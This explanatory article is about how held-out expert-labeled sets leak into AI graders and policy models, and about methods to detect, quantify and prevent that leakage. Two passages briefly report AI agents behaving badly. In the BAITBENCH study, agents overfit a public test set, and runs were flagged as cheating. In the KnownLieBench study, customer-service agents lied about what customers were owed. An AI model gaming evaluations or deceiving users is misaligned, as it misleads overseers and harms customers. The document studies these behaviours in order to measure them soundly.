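# Leakage of Held-Out Expert-Labeled Sets into Model Training and Grader Development

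## What a held-out expert-labeled set measures and how it leaks

AI developers often train models with automated graders. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes a response to a prompt. The grader scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some graders are reward models, networks that output a number for each response, and others are ordinary language models instructed to judge responses. Both kinds make mistakes, and training passes those mistakes on to the policy model. So developers check the grader against a trusted set, a small collection of prompts and responses that experts have labeled. The grader's agreement is the share of items on which it gives the same label as the expert.

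Suppose a company is building a model that answers patients' questions. Physicians read 200 of its answers and mark each one acceptable or not. The grader marks the same 200 answers and agrees with the physicians on 156 of them (78%). The company measures this agreement to estimate how often the grader will be right about the next million answers, which no physician will read.

### When agreement carries over to new answers

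If the 200 answers are a random sample of the kind of answers the grader will score, its agreement with the physicians on them will usually fall within about six percentage points of its agreement across a million such answers. That margin assumes that the 200 answers had no part in making the grader. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, state that a predictor's score on held-out data is a valid estimate because the predictor is independent of those data. Once the data influence the choice of predictor, the guarantee no longer holds. In an extreme case, a grader that consisted only of a list of the physicians' 200 verdicts would reach 100% agreement on those answers but could not grade any others.

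The policy model also has to be independent of the held-out set. The grader will score that model's answers, so the answers used to check the grader have to resemble the ones the model writes elsewhere.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built a task that isolates the effect of fitting the test labels. They gave AI agents a table of random numbers with labels drawn by coin flip, and let the agents score their predictions on a public test set as often as they liked. No rule can beat 50% on such data, so any steady score above 50% must come from fitting those particular labels, and it disappears on a hidden set with fresh coin flips. In runs that automated judges marked as cheating, the median fall in accuracy from public to hidden data was 25 points, against half a point in the other runs. (The judges could see the hidden scores, so the contrast is partly built in.)

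A trusted set is held out from a system if nobody has used it, directly or indirectly, to shape that system. A leak is any path by which information from the set shapes the grader or the policy model before the test. Whether a set is held out or has leaked therefore depends on which system is being tested. The same 200 answers can be held out from this year's grader but worthless for testing next year's if that grader is trained on them.

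Machine learning researchers have long studied this problem under the name leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined it as the introduction of information about the target that a modeler should not legitimately have. To prevent it, they proposed a "learn-predict separation", which keeps what a model learns from apart from what it must later predict. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every one, affecting 294 papers in total. In their own case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than decades-old logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

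Kapoor and Narayanan observe that in modeling competitions an outside organizer keeps the evaluation data from the entrants, whereas a scientist usually has the whole dataset while building the model, which is often how leakage starts. A grader's developers tend to be in the scientist's position, because the same team buys the labels, builds the grader and reports the agreement. Leakage can also occur without repeated items. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that placed different images of the same patient on both sides of the split. The equivalent for a medical grader would be five answers to one patient's question, with three in the grader's training data and two in the trusted set. No answer appears twice, but the physicians' verdicts on the three reveal a good deal about the other two.

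Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test data come from the wrong population, such as patients at a single hospital. A trusted set can have this fault without any information reaching a system early, so it is better to treat it as a separate problem with its own remedy.

### What leaks, and to which system

Each item in the trusted set includes a prompt, a response and a label, and may also include a rubric, the written criteria the physicians used to judge the response. The damage from a leak depends on which of these parts leaks and which system receives it, as the table shows.

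| What leaks | If the grader receives it | If the policy model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Little harm alone; some if the grader has also learned the right answer to the question | New answers to these prompts become untypical of the model's answers elsewhere |
| Responses | Familiar text without a verdict; probably a small effect | The model can repeat stored answers instead of composing its own |
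| Labels | The grader reproduces the physicians' verdicts, and agreement comes out too high | The model learns which answers physicians accept here, and does better on these questions than on new ones |
| Rubrics | Criteria written for single items serve as an answer key, and agreement comes out too high | Answers hit the listed criteria, whether or not the rest of the advice is sound |

A general rubric that the grader will also be given in daily use, such as "the answer must not delay urgent care", is part of the grader's design, so sharing it is not a leak. But if a physician wrote a criterion for one question, such as a particular drug interaction the answer has to mention, sharing it with the grader is a leak, because the grader won't be given such criteria for the new answers it grades.

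Leaked labels make the grader look more accurate than it is. The arithmetic below covers this case, which is the simplest. Prompts that leak into the policy model's training data are harder to reason about, because the 200 stored answers do not change when a later model trains on the questions. The harm comes when the company asks the new model those questions again, has physicians label the new answers, and treats the results as representative of the model's usual performance.

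There is some evidence that models answer problems they have trained on differently from unseen ones. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. They included half the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics contest in a model's training data and kept the other half out. Then they had the model solve each problem and asked it for a different solution. The model tended to stay with its original line of reasoning on the problems it had trained on, and departed from it more readily on the others. Reinforcement learning also narrows a model's answers to unseen problems, so the difference is one of degree. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, report a related rigidity in the internal representations of models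 that had trained on the test items. Both groups studied reasoning models, and Tao and colleagues used only mathematics and logic puzzles, so the findings may not apply to medical advice.

Narrower answers can distort a measurement of the grader because a grader's error rates depend on whose answers it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had one model, Gemma 4 31B, grade biology answers from two others. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the grader scored 0.53 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 on those of Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates made Gemma 3 appear 22 points less accurate than Qwen, with a confidence interval far from zero, when it was actually about 5 points more accurate. Fiedler compared two different models, so these numbers don't measure the effect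 of a leak. But a model that has trained on 200 questions answers them somewhat differently from new ones, and Fiedler's result is a reason not to assume that the grader's error rates carry over from one to the other.

### Four routes

The most obvious way for a held-out set to leak is through reuse in training data. For example, someone assembling material for the next training run might find a folder of patients' questions with physician-approved answers and add it because it suits the run's needs. The material can also enter training in altered form. Prasad and colleagues point to earlier work on paraphrased test items, which a search for matching text misses, and on training datasets derived from a benchmark.

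Leakage through publication takes longer. A team posts its set so that others can check its results, a web crawler collects the page, and later models train on the crawl. If the grader and the policy model start from the same pretrained model, one posting exposes both to the set.

Information from a held-out set can leak into a grader through repeated revision, even if the grader never trains on any of the items. A developer reads the 44 of 200 answers on which the grader and the physicians disagree, rewrites the grader's instructions, and tests again on the same 200. After twenty rounds, the instructions are fitted to these particular physicians and answers.

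The remaining leakage route is testing a grader on labels it was trained on. Physicians' time is expensive, and a team that has paid for 200 labels will be tempted to train a reward model on all of them and then report how well the model agrees with those same labels. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as "no test set" and call it a textbook example of overfitting. The overlap is much harder to spot when the grader comes from another company, because the buyer cannot inspect its training data.

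### How far a leak moves the figure

When a leak touches only some of the items, measured agreement is a weighted average:

measured agreement = (1 − c) × true agreement + c × agreement on seen items

Here c is the share of the set that has leaked, and true agreement is the grader's agreement on answers it has not seen. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, derived an equation of this form for code datasets, where near-copies of files often appear in both the training and test data. He found that these duplicates sometimes inflated reported performance by up to 100%.

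Suppose 60 of the 200 medical answers were in the grader's training data with their labels, which makes c 0.3. The grader matches the physicians on 98% of those 60 and on 78% of new answers, so the company measures agreement of 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.84.

The six-point error is about as large as the sampling error in a set of 200, so a result of 84% would not seem surprising. Unlike sampling error, which can go either way and shrinks as the set grows, this leak raises measured agreement, and a larger set with the same leaked share would be off by the same six points. The usual 95% interval around 84% runs from about 79% to 89%, which excludes the true value of 78%.

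If the company knew which 60 items had leaked, it could drop them and use the other 140, with a slightly wider margin of error, but it usually doesn't know. Using the formula also means assuming that the leak hasn't affected the unleaked items and that the leaked items were no easier than the rest to begin with, which is reasonable when individual labels have leaked. The formula doesn't help when a developer has rewritten the grader's instructions twenty times against the whole set, because no unseen items remain to include in the average.

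### The error in a corrected pass rate

Agreement is seldom the last number anyone computes. The company also wants to know what share of the policy model's answers are acceptable, and the share that the grader passes is a biased guide to that. The correction needs two quantities from the trusted set. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes; specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The grader's passes are a mixture of the acceptable answers it rightly passes and the unacceptable ones it lets through:

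observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation. Its account of the formula's accuracy assumes that the labeled answers and the new ones are independent samples.

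Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, which gives the running example's 78% agreement if physicians accept 30% of the trusted set. If it passes 40% of 20,000 new answers, the corrected acceptance rate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. At that rate, 5,000 answers are acceptable and 15,000 are not. The grader passes 4,250 of the acceptable answers and 3,750 of the unacceptable ones, for a total of 8,000, so nearly half of the answers it passes are bad advice.

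Now suppose 150 of the 200 items leaked, and the grader gets 98% of those right, acceptable and unacceptable alike. Its measured sensitivity rises to about 0.95 and its specificity to about 0.92. The grader is no better than before and still passes 40% of the new answers, but the formula now returns 0.32 / 0.87, or 37%, compared with about 31% when only 60 items leaked. Because the leak makes the grader look almost perfect, the formula makes only a small correction to the raw 40%.

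A leak can therefore lower the policy model's estimated pass rate as well as raise it. With these numbers, the leaked estimate is too high when the true pass rate is below about 63% and too low when it is above that. A model with 80% acceptable answers would get an estimate of 75%.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the trusted set and the new answers contain different proportions of acceptable answers, as they do in the example (30% and 25%). But sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the trusted set to the new answers, and leaked labels corrupt both numbers, along with the error bars. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the company would report 25%, plus or minus ten percentage points, with clean labels, but it reports 37%, plus or minus four, with leaked ones.

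## Dividing the labels before building a grader

A company with 200 physician-labeled answers can use the labels to help developers build a grader that accepts what physicians accept, or to measure how often the finished grader is right. It can't use the same label for both purposes with the same grader. So before building starts, the company divides the set into a tuning split, which developers may consult while they work, and a final split, which they keep for one last test.

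If the finished grader could have been different had the physician given the opposite verdict on an answer, then the label for that answer helped to build the grader and can no longer test it fairly.

### How labels get into a grader

Expert labels can enter a grader in five ways.

- Training: a reward model adjusts its parameters until its scores fit the labels, and a large one can end up storing individual verdicts.
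- Worked examples: a developer pastes labeled answers into the instructions of a language model, which then has those verdicts in front of it whenever it grades. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tried this with small models that check responses against European AI and privacy rules. Five labeled examples for each of five criteria raised agreement for three of the four models, by up to 11.8 points. Dussert scored 44 cases from a collection of 49. If the 25 examples came from that collection, at least 20 of the 44 scored cases had their answers in the prompt.
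- Retrieval: software looks up the labeled cases most similar to the answer at hand and adds them to the prompt. Any label in the pool might turn up, so retrieval uses up the whole pool. If the pool includes the test answer itself, the closest match will be that answer with its own label.
- Choice of checkpoint: training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and developers keep the one that agrees best with the experts. The parameters never fit these labels directly, but the winner usually owes some of its lead to luck on these particular items. The same applies when developers use labels to choose between models or to set the score at which an answer passes.
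- Rewriting instructions: the labels reach the grader through a developer who reads its mistakes, as in the earlier example of twenty revisions. The effect tends to grow with the number of revisions.

### Making the split

The order of the steps matters, because nobody can make a label held out again after a developer has learned from it.

1. Decide which items belong together. Two answers form a group if the verdict on one helps to predict the verdict on the other, for instance because they answer the same question, draw on the same patient record, come from the same template or have the same physician's label.
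2. Merge overlapping groups. If answers 1 and 2 share a question, and answers 2 and 3 share a patient record, all three stay together.
3. Assign whole groups to the two splits at random, keeping the mix of topics similar on both sides.
4. Store the final labels where the grader's developers can't read them, or have the experts label the final split only after the grader is finished.
5. Build the grader from the tuning split alone. If the work involves both training and choosing a checkpoint, divide the tuning split again, also by group.
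6. Freeze the model version, instructions, examples, retrieval pool and pass mark. Then run the grader on the final split once and report the result.

To group by expert, the company has to assign physicians to the two splits before they start labeling. If three physicians each label all 200 answers, every answer shares a physician with every other, and step 2 merges the whole set into one group. With separate physicians, the final split shows whether the grader agrees with physicians whose verdicts weren't used to build it, although if that split has only one or two physicians, the result depends a lot on who they are. A company that only wants to reproduce one panel's judgment can let the same physicians label both splits, but it should then claim agreement with that panel, not with physicians in general.

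The most common mistake is probably to split answers at random when several of them respond to the same question. Suppose the 200 answers include five for each of 40 questions, and someone randomly puts 100 in the tuning split and 100 in the final split. For a given answer in the final split, the chance that the other four answers to its question are also there is 99/199 × 98/198 × 97/197 × 96/196, or about 6%. So about 94 of the 100 final answers have at least one labeled answer to the same question in the tuning split.

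Now suppose physicians accept 90% of the policy model's answers to 20 of the questions and 10% of its answers to the other 20. A grader could ignore the answer it is grading, find one labeled answer to the same question in the tuning split, and repeat that verdict. Two answers to the same question get the same verdict with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. For the few answers with no match, the grader guesses. It would agree with the physicians on about 80% of the final split, but only half the time on new questions, where it has to guess.

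If the company had kept each question's five answers in the same split, with 20 questions in each, this grader would have scored about 50% on the final split. Real graders are less crude, but a reward model can still learn from the tuning split that answers about a certain drug tend to fail. A retrieval system behaves much like the imaginary grader, because the nearest match to an answer is often another answer to the same question.

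*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for judging whether AI agents respect people's privacy, keeps at most one pair of responses per scenario and is split by pair, so no scenario appears in both the training and test sets. Topics and types of action are balanced across the 1,150 training pairs and 200 test pairs. The 599 annotators received random batches of items, so some may have labeled items in both sets, but each contributed only about six annotations, too few for any one person's preferences to have much influence.

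### What a final split costs

Developers can't use the labels in the final split to build the grader, and enlarging the split improves the precision of the measured agreement only slowly. If a grader agrees with the experts on a share p of n independent items, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows this interval for 80% agreement.

| Items in the final split | Interval if every item has its own question | Interval with five answers per question |
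|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 68% to 92% |
| 200 | 74% to 86% | 72% to 88% |
| 500 | 76% to 84% | 75% to 85% |

With 50 items, the company can't reliably distinguish a grader that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval around a grader's accuracy takes about four times as many labels.

The right-hand column is wider because a grader that misjudges one answer about a drug will probably misjudge others about the same drug. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between the grader's errors on them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes a ρ of 0.3, so the factor is 2.2 and 200 answers carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Real values of ρ will differ, but buying labels for new questions is nearly always better than buying them for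 more answers to the old ones.

In Dussert's example, each criterion has about ten cases with four yes-or-no questions per case. Treating the 40 questions as independent gives a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but Dussert puts the true margin closer to 30. That is the worst case, in which a grader gets all four questions in a case right or all four wrong (a ρ of 1), so the true margin is probably between 15 and 30 points.

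Splitting the set also widens the margin of error on the corrected pass rate. In the earlier example, the margin was ten points with all 200 labels held out, and it grows to about 14 points with 100 in the final split.

The number of labels to set aside for tuning depends on the kind of grader. A developer can write decent instructions for a language model after studying a few dozen labeled answers, so most of the physicians' time can go to the final split. A reward model needs far more data, so a company that trains one will usually have to buy cheaper labels for training and save the experts for the test. Tamber and colleagues collected at least three opinions per test item and at least two per training item. Collecting more for the test makes sense because a noisy label in the final split can cause a correct grade to be counted as wrong.

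Cross-validation uses every answer in a small set for both building and testing. The company divides the 200 answers into five groups, builds a grader on four and tests it on the fifth, then rotates until each group has been the test group once. The result describes the building procedure rather than any one grader. The method works only when software does all the building, because a developer who rewrites the instructions can't forget the errors they read in one group before moving on to the next.

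### The gold set in Skywork-Reward-V2

A set that developers call validation data can still shape the grader at almost every step. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe eight open reward models that they built for the company Skywork AI and trained on 26 million preference pairs. Each pair contains a conversation, two candidate responses and a label for the better one. A reward model agrees with the label if it gives that response the higher score.

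The gold set contains fewer than 500,000 pairs that human annotators verified. The annotators used search engines and language models as aids but made the final decisions themselves. The silver set contains pairs that language models labeled. Liu and colleagues start by assigning the gold set to validation and the silver set to training, then repeat the following steps for eight rounds.

1. They train a reward model on the silver set and keep the checkpoint that agrees best with the gold set.
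2. They find the gold pairs on which this checkpoint is wrong or unsure, and search a large pool of unverified pairs for similar ones. The number they retrieve depends on p, the probability that the checkpoint assigns to the human's choice. If p is 0.5 or less, they take eight similar pairs. Otherwise they take 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 brings in four pairs and a p of 0.9 brings in one.
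3. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels.
4. New human labels go into the gold set and new model labels into the silver set.

After the last round, Liu and colleagues train a separate reward model on all the gold pairs and use it to help filter tens of millions of further pairs. So gold labels affect the final models through training, retrieved examples and the choice of checkpoint. Step 2 automates what a developer does when reading the errors, since each mistake on a gold pair determines what the next model learns from.

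The gold set is therefore a tuning split, and a useful one. In a comparison on an early version of the data, reward models built with human guidance averaged 83.0 on public benchmarks after eight rounds, against 74.5 for a version of the procedure with no human labels. Checking whether the models had seen those benchmarks requires separate tests. But agreement with the gold set can't show how well the pipeline does on new pairs.

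Liu and colleagues relabeled the gold pairs by several methods and compared the results with the original human labels. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, language models alone agreed with the original label 75% of the time, and people without language-model tools agreed 81% of the time. The full method, which adds human curation and retrieved gold examples, reached 93%.

That method retrieves its examples from the set it is being tested on, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether the search excluded the pair under test. Even if it did, a related pair could have revealed the answer. They removed a pair as a duplicate only if the conversation and both responses matched another pair's, so the gold set may contain several pairs from one conversation, and a search for similar conversations would find them. The 93% is therefore weak evidence that the method labels new pairs better than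 people do. The effect on outside benchmarks is a fairer test, and the retrieved examples raised the average score there by 0.9 points.

The evidence for the filter is better. Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of the pairs whose labels the filter had kept or reversed. The people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, compared with 71% and 60% when two older reward models did the filtering. They judged the pairs after the filter had run, so their judgments can't have shaped its decisions. However, Liu and colleagues give no sample sizes, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

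They also had a separate internal validation set with human labels. They scored the model on it after each round as a sanity check, and they state that these scores served "only as a reference" and that the pipeline did not depend on them. This is close to how a final split should work, except that they looked at it after every round instead of once at the end. No automatic step used the scores, but a bad score could lead someone to step in and make a repair, so the set still had some influence on the result, though probably a small one.

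Liu and colleagues also report that their best model in a later comparison agreed with people on 81.2% of an internal hold-out set, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They don't say whether they used the same set for the sanity checks. If they did, the 81.2% is slightly less independent than a result on a previously unused set would be.

### Three judge validations from 2026

Few teams that use a language model as a grader have close to half a million human labels. Three projects from 2026 checked their graders on 49 to 60 labeled items each, and they differ in what the grader or its developers had seen beforehand.

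*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test of whether customer-service agents lie about what customers are owed when the company would profit from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reads each dialogue and decides whether the agent made a false claim. To check the grader, two annotators labeled 60 dialogues without seeing its verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The team used half the dialogues for development. The annotators labeled the other half only after the team had finalized the grading prompt, so those labels can't have influenced its wording.

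The held-out labels could still influence the choice of model, because the team ran five candidate models on both halves and required each to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 on both, along with a limit on false positives. Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Screening models on the held-out half makes it part of the tuning split for that choice.

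It seems to have made little difference here. All five candidates scored at least 0.83 on the held-out half, and the three that failed had kappas between 0.58 and 0.64 on the development half. The team also chose GPT-5.1, which had the lowest held-out kappa of the five (0.831), partly because it always produced valid output. This rules out the usual worry that the winner was just lucky on the test items.

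The split is weaker on grouping. The held-out dialogues combine agent instructions and customer trust differently from the development ones, but the benchmark has only 112 cases and eight policy documents. The two halves very likely share policies, and if the team drew cases at random, about seven of the 30 held-out dialogues would reuse a case from development. This overlap matters less for a general grading prompt than it would for a trained reward model. All five candidates did better on the held-out half than on the development half, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce and suggests the held-out dialogues were easier.

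The held-out kappa of 0.831 supports the claim that GPT-5.1 with this prompt identifies lies much as the two annotators do in dialogues from these eight areas of customer service, though the figure is rough because it is based on 30 items. The overall agreement of 92.8% is weaker evidence because it includes the development half. Neither figure guarantees accurate deception rates. When the team regraded a sample of dialogues with Claude Haiku 4.5, the other candidate that passed, the measured rates differed by 5.4 points on average even without Haiku's malformed outputs, and by 16 points in the worst case. With either grader, though, the agents lied more under explicit instructions to deceive than under a business incentive alone.

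Dussert used the same labels to choose graders and to report how well they did. Phi-4-mini, the best of the four small models, agreed with the expected answers 69.1% of the time, averaged over three orderings of the questions. No model was best on every criterion, so Dussert assigned each criterion to the model with the highest agreement on it and scored the resulting panel on the same 49 cases. The panel reached 72.6% agreement, which Dussert takes as direct validation of the design.

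But the panel could not have scored lower than Phi-4-mini. Taking the best result on each criterion always gives an average at least as high as any single model's, even if the models are equally good and differ only by chance. Nearly all of the 3.5-point gain comes from transparency, where the panel replaces Phi-4-mini (50.0%) with Qwen3 1.7B (66.7%) based on ten cases. Rankings based on so few cases are unstable. Gemma 3 4B led on transparency with 80.0% when the questions were in their original order, but fell to about 55% when Dussert reordered them.

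Dussert had also used agreement on an earlier version of the collection to revise the format of the grading prompt, so the results for single models may be somewhat high as well. Since this kind of reuse tends to raise agreement, the low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones. Mistral 7B agreed with only 51.5% of the expected answers, close to what coin flips would give, and reuse can't explain such a low score. The figures support the conclusion that none of these models is reliable enough to use alone, but they don't show that the panel would beat Phi-4-mini on new cases.

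Developers can use labels to assign graders to criteria, as long as they score the panel on different cases. Dussert could estimate the panel's advantage more fairly without any new labels by making the assignments on 48 cases, scoring the panel on the 49th, and repeating this so that each case is held out once.

Tamber and colleagues deliberately showed their graders human annotations. Each item in their dataset consists of a task for an AI agent and two responses to it. People recruited online had annotated whether each response revealed private information or left out something the task required. Tamber and colleagues then labeled 60 responses themselves and measured how well four language-model graders agreed with those labels. For privacy violations, the mean kappa was 0.45 when the graders saw no annotations, 0.54 when they saw the annotations of the other response to the same task,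 and 0.59 when they also saw the annotations of the response they were judging.

The 0.59 partly reflects copying. The majority verdict of the online annotators agrees with Tamber and colleagues' own labels at a kappa of 0.62, so a model could score about that high by repeating what it had been shown. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the 0.54 as more representative. The differences are also uncertain because there are only 60 responses. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 0.59 to 0.67 and back to 0.59 across the three conditions.

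Showing the grader the other response's annotations is legitimate here, although it resembles the mistake of splitting five answers to one question at random. A test should give the grader the information it will have in use. When Tamber and colleagues train a policy model, their grader scores new responses to tasks that already have two annotated responses, and its prompt always includes those annotations. The test prompt included annotations for only one response, so the match isn't exact, but neither prompt includes a verdict on the response being scored.

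The 0.54 therefore applies only to tasks that people have already annotated. A new task has no annotations for the models to read, so the 0.45 is the better estimate. Tamber and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with one another when they saw the annotations, with the mean kappa for privacy violations rising from 0.47 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because four models that read the same annotations will tend to agree even where the annotations are wrong.

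The reward models that Tamber and colleagues trained on their 1,150 training pairs may be a better option for new tasks. They score a response without any annotations in the prompt, and their results matched the human judgment, whether a preference or a tie, in 77% to 83% of the 200 test pairs.

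## Limiting how often developers consult the set

The final labels can leak even if developers never see them, because every score computed on the labels reveals a little about them. Suppose a team sees only the percentage of 200 labeled answers on which a grader agrees with the physicians. The team writes 50 grading prompts, scores each one and keeps the best. Even though no answer or label has entered any training data or prompt, the chosen prompt's score is too high, because the team picked it partly for happening to do well on these 200 answers.

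### The best of many prompts

Assume that every prompt truly agrees with the physicians on 80% of answers. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, so scores of 77% and 83% are both unremarkable. The best of k scores will on average be about

80% + e(k) × 2.8 points

where e(k) is the expected largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.75 for 200.

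| Prompts tried | Expected best score, unrelated errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 84% | 82% |
| 50 | 86% | 83% |
| 200 | 88% | 84% |

In every row, the winner would score about 80% on a fresh set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of the same bias in text annotation, where the language model's parameters never change.

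The right-hand column is more realistic because most prompts are revisions of one another and fail on the same answers. If two prompts that are each 80% accurate had unrelated errors, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the answers. If they are both right or both wrong on 92%, the correlation between their errors is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. Luck that all the prompts share moves every score together, so it gives none of them an advantage. The winner's expected excess is therefore multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or 0.5. The shared luck remains as the ordinary sampling error of a 200-item set.

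Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity among 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were unrelated. This gives a correlation of about 0.6, which is enough to cut the excess by more than a third.

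Prompts also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer is usually sensible. Suppose the true agreement of 50 prompts varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the sampling error has the same standard deviation, and the prompts' sampling errors are unrelated. The top scorer will then score about 89% on average, while its true agreement will average about 84.5%. The team has found a better grader than it started with, but reporting 89% would overstate that grader's agreement by about 4.5 points.

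### A margin for several versions

If the team writes all its prompts before scoring any of them, it can allow for the number of attempts by widening the margin of error. A standard inequality puts the chance that one score misses the truth by more than ε at no more than 2 exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of labels. For k prompts, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure rate δ gives

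ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 200 labels and a δ of 5%, the margin is 12 points for 10 prompts, 14 for 50 and 15 for 200. The margin is conservative, but it grows very slowly with the number of prompts.

Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that the formula fails once developers write each prompt after seeing the last one's score, because the prompts then depend on the labels. To repair the bound, the team would have to count every prompt it might have written. A score on 200 answers can take 201 values, and each could lead to a different second prompt, so there are up to 201² possible third prompts. For n answers and k rounds, Mania and colleagues count (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible prompts in the last round. With this count, the formula gives a margin of about 36 points for ten rounds, which is too wide to be useful.

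That is a worst case, but Blum and Hardt use a simple attack to show that adaptive reuse can do more damage than trying many fixed versions. The attacker submits random guesses at the hidden labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each guess the attacker keeps is slightly better than chance on these particular labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. For 200 labels drawn by coin flip, a rough calculation gives the combined guess a score of about 65% after 100 submissions and 78% after 400, even though its true accuracy is 50%.

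In general, the attack's bias grows like √(k/n), whereas the bias from picking the best of k fixed versions grows only like √(ln k / n). A team that scores dozens of prompts, keeps the above-average ones and combines their answers by vote is following the same procedure as the attack, with prompts in place of random guesses.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed putting a program between the developers and the held-out labels. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, can be used to test a grader.

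1. Developers submit a grader, and the program computes its agreement on the tuning split and on the final split.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the tuning score, which the developers could have computed themselves. All they learn is that the two scores are close.
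4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the final-split score with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect what a program releases. If no single label affects the answers much, developers can't use the answers to fit the labels. Dwork and colleagues prove that, however developers choose their graders, with high probability every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of labels, as long as the number of overfitted submissions grows more slowly than the square of the number of labels.

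They tested the idea on data with no signal. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was above 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was valid. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry some signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

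A set of a few hundred labels is too small for the guarantee. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, answering 50 questions to within ten points at 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million labels, even with a budget of one. They note that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used a less cautious threshold of four points. That worked because, with 10,000 items on each side, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of only 0.7 points. With 100 labels on each side and a grader that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 5.7 points. The gap would then exceed four points by chance nearly half the time, which would soon use up the budget.

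Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme, SparseValidate, which suits small sets better. Developers ask yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a grader scores below a stated threshold, and the program stops answering after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of "yes" answers. Because few different sequences of answers are possible, the scheme protects the holdout set without added noise.

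### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for public leaderboards, where the best score so far is what matters. Its basic form needs one setting, a step size.

1. The program stores the best score released so far.
2. Developers submit a new version, and the program scores it on the hidden labels.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than the step size, the program releases it, rounded to the nearest step, and stores it.
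4. Otherwise the program repeats the old best score, so the developers can't tell whether the new version was slightly better, slightly worse or terrible.

The Ladder doesn't release the small fluctuations in score that an adaptive developer would otherwise fit. Since a score can climb only so many steps between 0 and 100%, few different histories are possible, and the bound doesn't have to cover the enormous number of branches described above. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score stays within roughly (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however developers choose their submissions.

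A small expert set can't provide this guarantee either. By their formula, holding the error to ten points over ten submissions at 95% confidence requires about 26,000 labels. With 200 labels, the guaranteed margin is more than 50 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so dividing the work among several people requires more labels if each has a separate ladder.

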